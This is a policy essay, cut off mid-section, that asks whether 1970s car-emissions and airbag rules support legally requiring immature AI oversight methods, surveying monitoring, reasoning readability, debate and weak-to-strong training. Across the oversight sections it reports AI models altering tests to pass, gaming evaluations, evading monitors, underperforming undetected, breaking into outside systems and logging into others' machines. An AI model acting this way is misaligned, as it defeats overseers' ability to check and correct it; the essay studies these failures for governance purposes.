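# Technology-forcing regulation as a precedent for requiring immature AI oversight methods

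## What technology forcing means, and what it would mean for AI oversight

A technology-forcing rule is a legal requirement that existing commercial practice cannot yet meet, with a deadline for compliance. The two best-known American examples date from 1970 and applied to the car industry. Congress amended the Clean Air Act that year to require 90% cuts in the hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide in car exhaust by 1975, and in nitrogen oxides by 1976. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the new federal car-safety agency, ordered carmakers to provide "passive" protection for front-seat occupants from July 1973 and for all occupants from July 1974. Passive protection, such as an airbag, works without the occupant doing anything, unlike an ordinary seat belt.

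Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, call this pair of rules close to an ideal natural experiment, since the same firms faced two new agencies at the same time and fought both. Carmakers cut their emissions, though later than Congress had planned, while the airbag rule was delayed and revised for years.

Some writers on AI policy now look to this history for guidance on supervising AI systems. Researchers have several methods for doing so, most of them unfinished. These writers ask whether a law could require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, to use the best of these methods anyway, and whether the requirement would improve them.

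### Rules that force and rules that spread

Many safety rules require something that already exists. Volvo made the three-point seat belt standard in 1959 and let every competitor use the design. Nine years later, federal law required seat belts in new American cars (Arbel, 2026, *Catalytic Regulation*). By then belts were shelf technology, meaning a method that already works somewhere but is not in general use, and the law spread them.

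Industry protest is a poor guide to whether a rule forces technology. Third Bit's *Unsafe at Any Algorithm* (2026), a blog essay that draws the parallel with AI, notes that carmakers called every safety requirement premature, including seat belts. Some of the devices that industry called unready had been ready for years, so a list of such devices is weaker evidence for technology forcing than it seems.

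The effect of requiring AI developers to follow the "state of the art" depends on the same distinction. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) quotes the European Commission's definition, which covers technique "accepted as good practice in technology" and need not extend to experimental research. A rule using that definition would spread existing practice. The study adds that researchers who propose safety measures for general-purpose models typically warn that little is known about the drawbacks, or that the methods are still at the research stage. Much of what a forcing rule would target therefore falls outside the Commission's definition. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, interprets the EU's Code of Practice for such models as a more demanding commitment to meet and exceed best practice.

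### Setting a result or naming a device

Regulators have two basic ways to write a requirement. A performance standard sets a result and lets firms choose how to reach it. The exhaust limits were performance standards that allowed 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons, 3.4 of carbon monoxide and 0.4 of nitrogen oxides per mile, and carmakers could meet them however they liked. A technology standard names the device or method that firms must use. It can make sense where manufacturers know far more than buyers do, and where requiring one method costs less than having every firm explore its own.

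Both performance standards and technology standards can force technology, as Lee and colleagues explain. A performance standard does so by setting a level that no current technology is thought able to reach. A technology standard does so by specifying a technology that is not yet fully developed but that experts expect to work once perfected. American law later used a technology standard when it required airliners to carry a collision-avoidance device that engineers were still developing.

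In practice the two overlap. Regulators often base the number in a performance standard on a prototype, and the standard then in effect requires that prototype. The airbag rule, for example, formally limited the injuries to a crash dummy in a frontal collision at up to 30 miles per hour, and any device that achieved this would comply. But the Secretary of Transportation, John Volpe, had already made clear in public that he meant airbags.

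Which type of standard suits an immature technology is disputed. *A Comprehensive Review and Systematic Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Regulation Policies* (2023) sorts technologies into "art", "craft" and "science" by how well engineers understand them. It recommends requiring a specific device at the "art" stage, where engineers work by trial and error, and it puts large general-purpose AI models there. It argues that a performance standard at that stage may amount to no regulation, because nobody has agreed what to measure. As historical evidence, it says the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made catalytic converters mandatory, but the law set limits in grams per mile. The example therefore shows a performance standard forcing an immature technology, which the paper treats as a recipe for disaster.

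The worry about measurement remains despite the mistake. A laboratory can measure the carbon monoxide from a tailpipe. For AI, however, *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) observes that almost all current standards concern process, meaning how a firm builds and governs its system, and that no major jurisdiction has yet set an acceptable failure rate for high-risk uses.

A best-available requirement obliges every firm to match the best method in use or demonstrated, however the law defines "best" and "available". It works like a technology standard in which the required method changes as the leading firms improve. Lee and colleagues repeat a caution from environmental economics that even under such rules, firms have little reason to advance the technology, because they earn nothing by exceeding the requirement. One could further argue that a developer which demonstrates a better but more expensive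 method gives the regulator grounds to make it use that method. A best-available requirement tied to methods in general use will spread those methods, but to force new technology it must also cover methods that have been demonstrated and are not yet in general use.

### What AI oversight is

An oversight method is a procedure by which people or trusted systems check what an AI model does and correct it. During training, people may rate the model's answers, and the training process then makes the kinds of answers they rate highly more likely. When the model is in use, a person or another program may inspect its actions and block bad ones.

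All of this depends on the overseer's ability to tell good work from bad. If a model writes code that its reviewer cannot follow, the reviewer relies on signs such as whether the code passes its tests, and training on those signs rewards passing tests by any means. In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Delaney, Guest and Araujo describe an experiment in which a model altered a test so that its existing code would pass, after writing in its reasoning that it would "fudge" the test. A reviewer who saw only the result would have seen that the code passed.

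Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to keep working when the model is more capable than its overseer. In one such method, debate, two AI models argue for opposing answers before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, and training rewards the model that convinces the judge. Debate is meant to let the judge recognise an error they could not have found alone, once the opposing model points it out.

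Weak-to-strong training uses a weaker supervisor's judgments to train a stronger model. The aim is for the stronger model to draw on what it already knows and avoid copying its supervisor's mistakes. Researchers study this by using a small model as the supervisor, standing in for humans who may one day have to supervise systems more capable than they are.

Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer. In chain-of-thought monitoring, a person or another model reads those steps for signs of misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls this a new and fragile opportunity. It is fragile because the method is worthless if the written reasoning doesn't match the model's behaviour. For this reason, the *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises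 developers to avoid training the reasoning to "look nice".

### The argument in premises

Laid out step by step, the case for treating AI oversight like exhaust control runs as follows.

1. Good oversight costs a developer money, speed or performance, and rivals who skip it gain. So no developer adopts it alone.
2. Lawmakers have met this problem before, and by writing requirements and dates into law they obtained devices that industry called unready.
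3. Oversight methods resemble those devices in the respects that made the rules work.
4. A best-available requirement could therefore obtain oversight that competition will not supply.

The first premise is well supported. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that one careless AI developer could devastate the whole industry while its competitors bear most of the cost, so it expects developers to take much less care than is efficient. Delaney and colleagues find the same structure in chain-of-thought monitoring. Models that do not reason in human language might perform as well for less money. Everyone might be better off if all developers kept the reasoning readable, but each has reason to fear being the only one that does. They call what developers give up by keeping it readable the "monitorability tax". *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, a post by one of the paper's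 co-authors, says that nobody can know how large this tax is until an unreadable model beats the readable ones, and that any agreement is unlikely to hold if the tax proves large.

Companies sometimes adopt safety measures without being required to. Ford found in 1956 that safety did not sell cars, but Volvo fitted its three-point seat belt in 1959 without waiting for a law and built a reputation on it. Frontier AI developers already publish some measurements of how well others can monitor their models. The argument for technology forcing needs only the weaker claim that developers adopt less oversight than the public would want.

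*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models this weaker version as a market in which one provider supplies an AI model and other firms build products on it. The regulator sets a minimum level of safety investment behind each finished product. Where firms already invest something, they invest less than would be best for society, and a moderate minimum always helps. Where they invest nothing, a moderate minimum helps if the market is not too competitive or if the provider has little bargaining power. Too high a minimum can drive the provider out of the market. These results assume perfect enforcement, and the outcomes of the car cases depended largely on enforcement, so the model supports the idea of a mandate without showing that firms would comply with a real one.

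The second premise is true of some rules and false of others, as the exhaust and airbag cases together show. The argument therefore depends mostly on the third premise. That premise is a claim about AI, so the history of car regulation cannot establish it.

### Who has made the comparison

Nobody seems to have published the argument whole. Several authors have made a part of it.

The 2023 review with the art, craft and science scheme comes closest on the historical side, since it offers the catalytic converter as a model for governing immature AI, but it does not ask which supervision methods a regulator should require. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, also relies on environmental law. He credits California's zero-emission vehicle mandate with starting the electric-car revolution, and cites a meta-analysis of 58 studies in which environmental rules consistently drove innovation.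 He argues against the belief that safety rules must make a country lose its technological lead. If he is right, a demanding rule need not ruin the industry it governs. That would not show that such a rule could bring a supervision method into existence, and electric cars are weak evidence that it could, since customers want them for their own sake.

Delaney and colleagues come closest from the AI oversight side. They explain why competition may destroy a particular oversight method and list domestic regulation as one remedy, alongside voluntary and international agreements. Their argument rests on the coordination problem and doesn't depend on any precedent from car regulation.

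Arbel draws the opposite lesson from the same automotive history. He writes that there is no "three-point seat belt for AI" yet, and that too little is known about making models safe to say what a mandate should require. He would start with rewards, such as tax credits for safety research, preference in government purchasing, and public prizes, which might produce the knowledge that a later mandate needs. His reasoning is partly political, since he sees little support in Washington for prohibitions. His technical argument is the more serious challenge because it contradicts the third premise.

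Other publications use car safety to make related points. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) draws lessons from the seat belt and warns that AI allows less time to learn them. The Regulatory Review's *New Technology Requires New Regulatory Ambitions* (2023) cites as an example the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a nonprofit that helped shift attention from preventing crashes to surviving them, and some of the responsibility from drivers to carmakers.

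Most actual proposals for AI oversight ask for less than the best available methods. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group, wants minimum federal standards that define what counts as adequate. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* asks developers only to publish certain indicators. California passed a law in September 2026 that sets up a framework for independent organisations to test frontier models before release. Albergotti (2026), in *US needs nimble approach to technological governance*, responded that such laws go out of date almost at once, and that AI oversight may be impossible and too expensive. Carmakers made similar complaints about safety equipment.

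### What has to hold

The analogy works only under certain conditions, the most basic of which is a believable deadline. A firm that expects a postponement saves money by waiting. The economists David Gerard and Lester Lave, whose work Lee and colleagues discuss, attribute much of the difference between the two car rules to NHTSA's ability to delay its own standards and to carmakers finding the EPA harder to fight. A suspension clause, which lets a regulator postpone a deadline if stated conditions are met, can therefore matter a great deal.

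The method must also be close enough to ready. Regulators who misjudge the technology, or the industry's capacity to improve it, may require one that is needlessly expensive or never meets the goal. Lee and colleagues fault Gerard and Lave for treating the devices as black boxes and assuming that both were ready when the law required them.

In their own account, the component suppliers who worked with the carmakers on the new equipment played a large part. AI has few obvious counterparts to these suppliers, partly because outsiders cannot examine the largest models. In *Position*, Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), who work at the company Martian, propose that the law require large laboratories to release small "analog" models, trained similarly to their biggest ones, so that others could develop safety methods on them.

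A requirement also needs a workable test. *Certified Safe* (2024), which models its proposals for AI on aircraft certification, argues that a requirement is untenable unless a reliable test for it exists or soon will. The test must miss few real problems and flag few harmless cases. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) doubt that AI has such a test. They argue that current regulation rests on the mistaken assumption that benchmarks can validate an AI system as crash tests validate a car.

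If a rule requires a method before it is mature, the method's faults will show up in use, so the rule has to allow for corrections. Chain-of-thought monitoring already raises this concern. In a post on keeping reasoning readable, the co-author leans towards preserving readability but remains undecided, because the risk that the effort backfires "does seem real".

Under a best-available requirement, a regulator needs a way to learn what the leading firms do and turn it into an obligation for the rest. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggests one. Developers would submit safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to release, and regulators would turn the best practices in them into precise rules for later systems of similar capability. This depends on what developers disclose, and *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* found that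 none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publishes all of the indicators it recommends.

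## How well AI oversight methods work now and what they cost

Developers already run some oversight methods on their most capable models and have tried others only in experiments. The readier a method is, the more a requirement to use the best available methods would spread its use rather than force developers to improve it.

### Monitoring actions and reasoning

AI agents are models that carry out tasks on their own, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. They produce far more output than people can check. OpenAI considers it impractical, if not impossible, for a person to review more than 10,000 lines of complex code written by a more skilled programmer. Developers therefore leave most of the review to other programs.

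OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes one such system. It monitors the model's internal activity, tool use and written reasoning. Small detectors called activation classifiers check the internal activity each time the model produces a token (a word or part of a word). If a classifier finds a possible problem, the case goes to an automated investigator, then to investigators that use more computing power. These check the whole sequence of events for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

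Until the summer of 2026, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal coding agents and the training runs it considered riskiest, and left some other work with tools unmonitored. In July, agents taking one of its cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI now requires monitoring of all tests and all reinforcement learning (training by reward) that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. It also monitors Sol's successor, GPT-6 Astra, released in September, whenever the model uses tools, including when customers are using it.

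OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports retrospective tests suggesting that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in. Those safeguards also included filters and training to refuse harmful requests, so the tests do not isolate the effect of monitoring. OpenAI also ran the tests itself. If the finding is right, the company had working protection that it had not applied to its own test agents.

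The customer version of the monitor checks the model's reasoning and actions and stops a task that looks unauthorised. In ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may then have to review the action before the work continues. Tasks sent through OpenAI's programming interface simply stop. OpenAI warns that the monitor will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, even work with no apparent link to cybersecurity. It gives no false-alarm or miss rate in its descriptions of this version or the internal system.

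OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that misbehaved during limited internal use in ways the company's tests had not predicted. OpenAI suspended access, built a monitor that follows the whole course of a task, and then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. OpenAI reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it rated everything they missed as low-severity. In one missed case, the model found that a resource had disappeared and began logging into other machines, first its owner's and then, without success, those of other employees. Some people would consider that more serious, so the number of serious misses depends on who grades them. The test was also fairly easy, because OpenAI had used these same failures to improve its safeguards.

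### Whether the reasoning stays readable

Much of the value of these monitors comes from reading a model's chain of thought. In December 2025, OpenAI published 13 evaluations that measured how well a monitor could predict a model's behaviour from its written reasoning. Winsome Marketing, a marketing firm that summarised the study, reports that monitors that saw the reasoning did much better than monitors that saw only actions. Longer reasoning generally made monitoring easier.

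*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as whether a monitor can use a model's reasoning to determine that the model is taking dangerous actions. This requires that whenever a model succeeds at a harmful action it could not perform without reasoning, the text contains the incriminating part in a form the monitor can read. The paper proposes a simple check of whether a person can read and follow the text. A person's understanding sets a lower bound, since an AI monitor may understand more. The check would give early warning of a decline in monitorability but would not catch a model that was deliberately deceiving its reader.

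*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) describes two main ways monitorability can fail. The model may not write its reasoning down, or it may write it in a code. The text does not have to be a faithful record of everything the model computes, so irrelevant sentences and hidden reasoning on harmless tasks are not a problem. If the reasoning became unreadable, another AI system might be able to translate it, though the paper describes this as a possibility, not a working tool.

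OpenAI's newest model, Astra, is harder to monitor than its predecessor, Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra can control its written reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to include anything incriminating in it. Forkast, a news site, reports control scores of 16.1% for Sol and 60.9% for Astra.

*Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes OpenAI's account of how it tested this. OpenAI tested Astra under ordinary conditions, where the company did nothing to change the signals that reach the monitor, and under adversarial conditions, where it gave the model an incentive to evade monitoring. Under adversarial conditions, Astra could deliberately underperform on a test undetected, and it sometimes got past the internal monitors when told to carry out sabotage. OpenAI found no sign of coded reasoning and concludes that evasion may be largely limited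 to tasks that need little reasoning. This fits the theory, since a model can leave no trace in its reasoning if it can do the task without reasoning.

OpenAI plays down the result somewhat, pointing out that the findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade the monitor, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. The first point is only partly reassuring, because Astra's scores also fell on OpenAI's standard evaluations. The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"* quotes the system card, OpenAI's safety report on the model, as finding Astra's monitorability "significantly lower" than Sol's for most output lengths.

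The evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol varies in quality. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Better behaviour could explain the difference, but so could Astra giving its monitors less reasoning to read, to the extent that the flags depend on that reasoning. A second test is more informative because it counts actions. OpenAI gave both models extremely hard hacking tasks and left tempting targets in the surrounding infrastructure. Sol, without its production safeguards, went after them in 56% of runs and Astra in none. However, OpenAI cautions in a revision of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability, partly because models may recognise that they are in a test.

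Changes in model design could make the problem worse. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass the model's internal state through the same layers several times so that it can do more computation before it writes anything. Several safety experts told the magazine that they worried most about the precedent, since other companies might take the technique so far that no one could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting nonprofit, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* notes that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues that called the method fragile.

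Under a best-available requirement, the best method can get worse from one year to the next. If a rule required chain-of-thought monitoring but ignored the model's design, a developer could run the monitor as required and learn little from it.

### AI review of finished work

A developer can also have one model review another's work, such as a program or a proposed command, and return a score, a list of objections or a verdict. Developers already do this during training. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes "graders" at OpenAI, language models that score transcripts of another model's work to help determine that model's reward. In some training runs, OpenAI accidentally let graders see the model's reasoning, which can teach a model to hide its reasoning.

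Automatic review can also happen while agents work. OpenAI's agents have an "auto-review" step that can refuse an action, and the company tested how Astra responds to a refusal, starting each trial just after one. Astra could stop or look for a safer alternative, but OpenAI counted it as a failure if the model retried a similar command or exploited a weak setting to get round the reviewer. Astra never tried to bypass the review, although the description of the test gives no figure for retries.

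Earlier research suggests that weaker reviewers can be useful. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites many cases in which feedback from small, specialised checking models improved a stronger model in some respect. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a 2024 result in mathematics in which feedback on each reasoning step worked significantly better than feedback on the final answer alone.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents invent training methods to make small models safer, and a monitor read the code for each method before it could run. The monitor rejected any method that used test data, copied its training data from a frontier model or had a larger model generate data. Before each run the agent also had to write a short paper explaining its method, and another monitor rejected the method if the code did something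 materially different. Any later change to the code cancelled the approval. The agents and the code monitor ran on the same model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, so the project provides little evidence about how well a monitor can review a more capable agent.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied that harder case. They had language models play four games in which a "Houdini" tries to get something past a "Guard". From the results they gave every model two ratings, one for each role, using the Elo system from chess. If the Guard's rating is $E_G$ and the Houdini's is $E_H$, the Guard's chance of winning is

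$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

so a Guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins about one game in eleven. They then compared these game ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

In their account, skill at a game stays flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rises in a roughly straight line, and levels off when the model plays as well as the game allows. The slope of the rising part measures how much each role gains from extra general ability. The outlook for oversight is good when Guards gain faster than Houdinis.

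Backdoor Code is the game closest to reviewing finished work. The Houdini hides a flaw in a programming-competition solution. The altered program must still pass its original tests, fail on an input that the Houdini chooses, and not look suspicious to the Guard, who reads the code with all comments removed. Even the strongest Houdinis did not win much more than 50% of games against the weakest Guards. More capable Houdinis won more often because their altered programs were more likely to work, and their working backdoors were no harder to spot than those of weaker models.

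Houdinis still gained more from general ability than Guards did. From the fitted lines, Engels and colleagues estimate that oversight would succeed only 10% of the time when the Houdini's general rating is 400 points higher than the Guard's. The 50% figure, by contrast, comes from games the models played. The backdoors were also simple. Many would have been obvious to a person, whereas real attacks can spread across several files.

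### Debate and chains of overseers

Engels and colleagues also tested debate, with the debaters as Houdinis and the judge as the Guard. After three rounds of argument, the judge chose a side from the transcript, without seeing the text that the question was about. On questions designed to tempt people into common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no harder to judge. Results were similar on reading-comprehension and logic questions. On a set of yes-or-no questions, general ability made little difference in either role.

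Engels and colleagues call this promising because a specialist judge might cope with very persuasive debaters. But the estimates are discouraging when the gap in ability is large.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success when the Houdini is 400 points stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right answer after hearing both sides | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
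| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping its developer | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest score in the table, 51.7%, but a judge who picked at random would be right 50% of the time. A random player would almost never win the other games, so the 13.5% in Mafia reflects more skill. An earlier study from 2024, which *The Oversight Game* summarises, similarly found that weak models could judge strong ones in some settings, but not once the gap in ability became too large.

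These percentages already include an attempt to bridge the capability gap in stages. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly more capable one, which, once trusted, oversees the next. The gap at each step is smaller, but every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Three steps that each succeed 90% of the time all succeed about 73% of the time. The calculated best number of steps depended on the game. In debate, Mafia and Wargames, it increased with the total gap. In Backdoor Code, two steps were best for mid-sized gaps, but one was best for large gaps because attackers gain too much from extra ability.

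In the oversight game Wargames, a monitor and an AI send their plans to a narrator, who decides over five rounds whether the AI escapes. Monitors did better when they were more capable, while AIs trying to escape did not, yet oversight still had the lowest estimated success rate of the four games.

The paper acknowledges several limits. Its experiments used models told to behave deceptively, and a model that had learned to deceive during training might act differently. Its calculation treats the steps as independent, though a mistake at one step could carry over to the next. Debate also assumes that the two debaters really oppose each other, but capable models might cooperate to fool the judge, and some positions may be easier to argue whether or not they are true.

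OpenAI describes monitors, graders and security controls at some length in its August and September 2026 posts on its safeguards, but does not mention debate.

### Weak-to-strong training

Researchers usually score weak-to-strong training, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels, by the share of the performance gap recovered. According to Claw Times, a score of 0 means that the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means that it did as well as it would have with correct labels. Most earlier methods scored around 0.2.

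In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic tested whether its own models could improve on this. Human researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from the literature and reached 0.23. Jengar (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task*, reports that nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days. This took about 800 hours of automated work and cost $18,000.

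Anthropic concluded that automating this kind of research is already practical. A less favourable summary, *Claude AARs Beat Humans on Alignment, Fail in Production*, reports that the gains did not carry over from the laboratory to production and that the agents repeatedly gamed the test. One guessed the most common answers to maths problems, and another probed the evaluation server for the correct labels. The summary is a thin secondary source, but the two findings fit together, because an agent working to raise a score will discover some methods that raise the score without improving anything else.

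Chen and colleagues took more precautions against this. They studied ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. Five agents worked on each in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, spend about 30 minutes training a small open model with it, and receive a score from a separate evaluator. The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers kept one further benchmark entirely hidden. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

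The top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten problems. The improvements also held on models up to 4.7 times larger. Using several benchmarks at once mattered, because methods that agents developed against a single benchmark did not generalise.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the ten problems. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic reports that on deception, the automated methods closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on average, while the six researchers who worked on it closed 20%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favors the agents. The researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so benefited from luck.

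The numbers in this work are weaker evidence for scalable oversight than they appear. Chen and colleagues chose problems that already had good benchmarks and deliberately set aside tasks where people cannot easily tell whether an answer is right, including scalable oversight. They show that methods can improve quickly and cheaply once someone has built a sound measure. For a technology-forcing rule, this suggests that money spent on measurement may bring more progress than money spent on the methods themselves. Anthropic has since begun testing whether a weaker Claude model can reduce misbehaviour in a stronger, production-grade one.

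### What oversight costs

The clearest published cost is OpenAI's estimate that its expanded monitoring system adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run the models it monitors, though the figure varies widely between kinds of work. Because the percentage applies only to monitored work, monitoring must add a smaller percentage to the company's total computing. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that a spokesperson tied the figure to internal research. For the customer version, OpenAI says only that the computing cost is significant.

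Even a rough figure is useful for the argument about competition, because a rival that skipped this kind of monitoring could use the saved computing for training or to lower its prices. Better design might reduce the computing needed. OpenAI's system already runs lightweight detectors on everything and saves the compute-heavy investigators for suspicious cases. *The Oversight Game* takes the idea further with a proof that, under certain structural conditions, an AI agent can learn to keep oversight to a minimum without giving up safety guarantees.

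Monitoring also contributed to delays at OpenAI. The company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, and delayed parts of Astra's development and release. It is impossible to say how much of the delay came from monitoring, because OpenAI was also rebuilding its networks and isolating the computers that run model-written code, and it reports one set of delays for all three.

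Staff time is harder to estimate. An alert that pages three teams takes up their time even if it is a false alarm, but OpenAI has not said in its posts about the system how often this happens. It also hasn't said there how many hours people spend on human labelling, which means rating a model's answers for use in training.

The cost of developing new methods is better documented. Chen and colleagues estimate that an automated researcher costs about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. At $4 an hour, five agents running for the full 48 hours cost at most about $960 per problem, excluding the chips they trained on. Paying 28 people for a full eight hours would cost $33,600. These totals aren't directly comparable, because the people only supplied ideas, while the agents also tested theirs.

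The largest drawback of AI oversight may be lost performance. Nobody has measured the "monitorability tax" that Delaney and colleagues describe, meaning the performance given up to keep a model monitorable. Fortune describes Astra's architecture as more efficient, so its adoption may be an early case of a developer declining to accept that loss. The loss is easier to check for training methods. Chen and colleagues compared each trained model with the original on general knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions, and several of the methods proposed by humans failed that comparison.

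### From deployed to laboratory-only

Ranked by readiness, the methods fall in this order:

1. Monitoring of actions is the readiest. OpenAI applies it to all of Astra's work with tools, and an action leaves a record whether or not the model explains itself.
2. Monitoring of written reasoning runs in the same system and adds a good deal to it. It ranks lower because it depends on a property of the model that declined between Sol and Astra.
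3. AI review of finished work is in use, both in training and as a check on agents' actions. The evidence on how it copes with a more capable model comes from simple games.
4. Weak-to-strong training is still a laboratory method. Its best scores come from benchmarks that agents have learned to exploit, although Anthropic has begun trials on production-grade models.
5. Debate is the furthest from use. Its main results come from question-answering experiments, and when the debaters are much more capable than the judge, the estimated success rate is close to that of a coin toss.

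## How the 1970 Clean Air Act brought in the catalytic converter

In 1970 the catalytic converter was about as mature as several AI oversight methods are now. Engineers had made it work in tests, but no carmaker was selling it. Jongmin Lee's *Engineering the Environment* (2013), a history of the EPA's first decade, traces the device to Eugene Houdry, a French engineer who became concerned about smog late in his career and began making converters near Philadelphia. In 1962 General Motors engineers reported satisfactory tests of a converter licensed from Houdry's company.

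Carmakers had reasons not to adopt the converter. It was expensive, it came from outside firms, and the lead in ordinary petrol ruined it. Until 1962 GM also owned half of the largest producer of leaded petrol. An episode in California suggests that carmakers were holding back other technology too. In 1964 the state's pollution board approved four exhaust devices from outside firms, three of them converters. The carmakers did not want other companies' devices on their cars, and within two months they announced engine changes of their own that cut pollution further, which they promised for 1966 models.

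Before 1970, federal law gave carmakers little reason to develop emission controls quickly. From 1965 the government could set exhaust limits, but only ones that existing technology could meet. The cabinet secretary responsible complained in 1967 that the state of the art had "tended to meander along until some sort of regulation took it by the hand". The federal appeals court in Washington later quoted him in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), its ruling on the 1970 act.

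### A number, a date and a certificate

Congress changed the approach on 31 December 1970 by writing the size of the emission cuts into the Clean Air Act amendments, *Public Law 91-604* (1970). From model year 1975, new cars had to emit at least 90% less hydrocarbon (unburned fuel) and carbon monoxide than the rules allowed for 1970 models. From model year 1976, they had to emit at least 90% less nitrogen oxide than 1971 models actually did. Nitrogen oxides react with hydrocarbons in sunlight to form smog. The EPA converted these percentages into limits in grams per mile, such as 0.41 for hydrocarbons.

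Jongmin Lee describes these figures as meant to protect public health, whatever the cost or technical difficulty. In the summer of 1970, Delbert Barth, a federal health physicist, had calculated that acceptable air by 1980 would require cuts of 92% to 99% from 1967 levels.

The law did not require a particular device, so carmakers had to find their own way to meet the emission limits. They could not sell a new model without an EPA certificate showing that it met the limits, and they faced penalties of up to $10,000 for each car sold without one. Cars had to meet the limits for five years or 50,000 miles, whichever came first.

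The EPA had no power to change the percentages. The most it could do was suspend a limit for one year. A carmaker could apply from January 1972 for the 1975 limits, and the agency then had 60 days to hold a public hearing and decide. The Administrator, who heads the EPA, could agree only if he found that:

1. a suspension was essential to the public interest or to public health and welfare;
2. the company had made all good-faith efforts to meet the limits;
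3. the company had established that effective technology was not available, or had not been available long enough to comply in time;
4. a study by the National Academy of Sciences, and other information, had not indicated that the technology was available.

If the EPA administrator suspended a limit, he had to set an interim one at once, at the lowest level that available technology could reach at a reasonable cost.

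### The refusal of 1972

Volvo applied in March 1972, and International Harvester (a maker of trucks and farm machinery), Ford, Chrysler and GM followed within weeks. The EPA collected results from 500 test cars. Only one had met both limits, and none had completed 50,000 miles. On 12 May its first Administrator, William Ruckelshaus, nevertheless refused all five applications.

His case rested on a prediction. The agency took a car's emissions after 4,000 miles, when a new engine has settled down, and multiplied them by a deterioration factor to estimate its emissions at the end of the period the law covered:

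$$E_{50{,}000} = E_{4{,}000} \times D$$

The agency first adjusted the companies' test results to account for traces of lead in the fuel, differences between prototypes and production cars, and one replacement of the catalyst after 25,000 miles.

The predictions depended heavily on $D$, the ratio of a car's emissions at 50,000 miles to its emissions at 4,000 miles. For hydrocarbons from Ford's cars, the EPA calculated an average $D$ of 0.80, which meant that the cars would get cleaner with age. The National Academy of Sciences had used 2.5. A car that emitted 0.3 grams per mile at 4,000 miles would emit 0.24 at 50,000 miles using the EPA's figure, which met the limit of 0.41, but 0.75 using the academy's. GM had done little testing of the type of catalyst the EPA thought best, so the agency estimated GM's results by taking emissions from GM cars with no converter and applying the performance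 of a converter that other firms, mainly Ford, had tested.

### Who had to prove what

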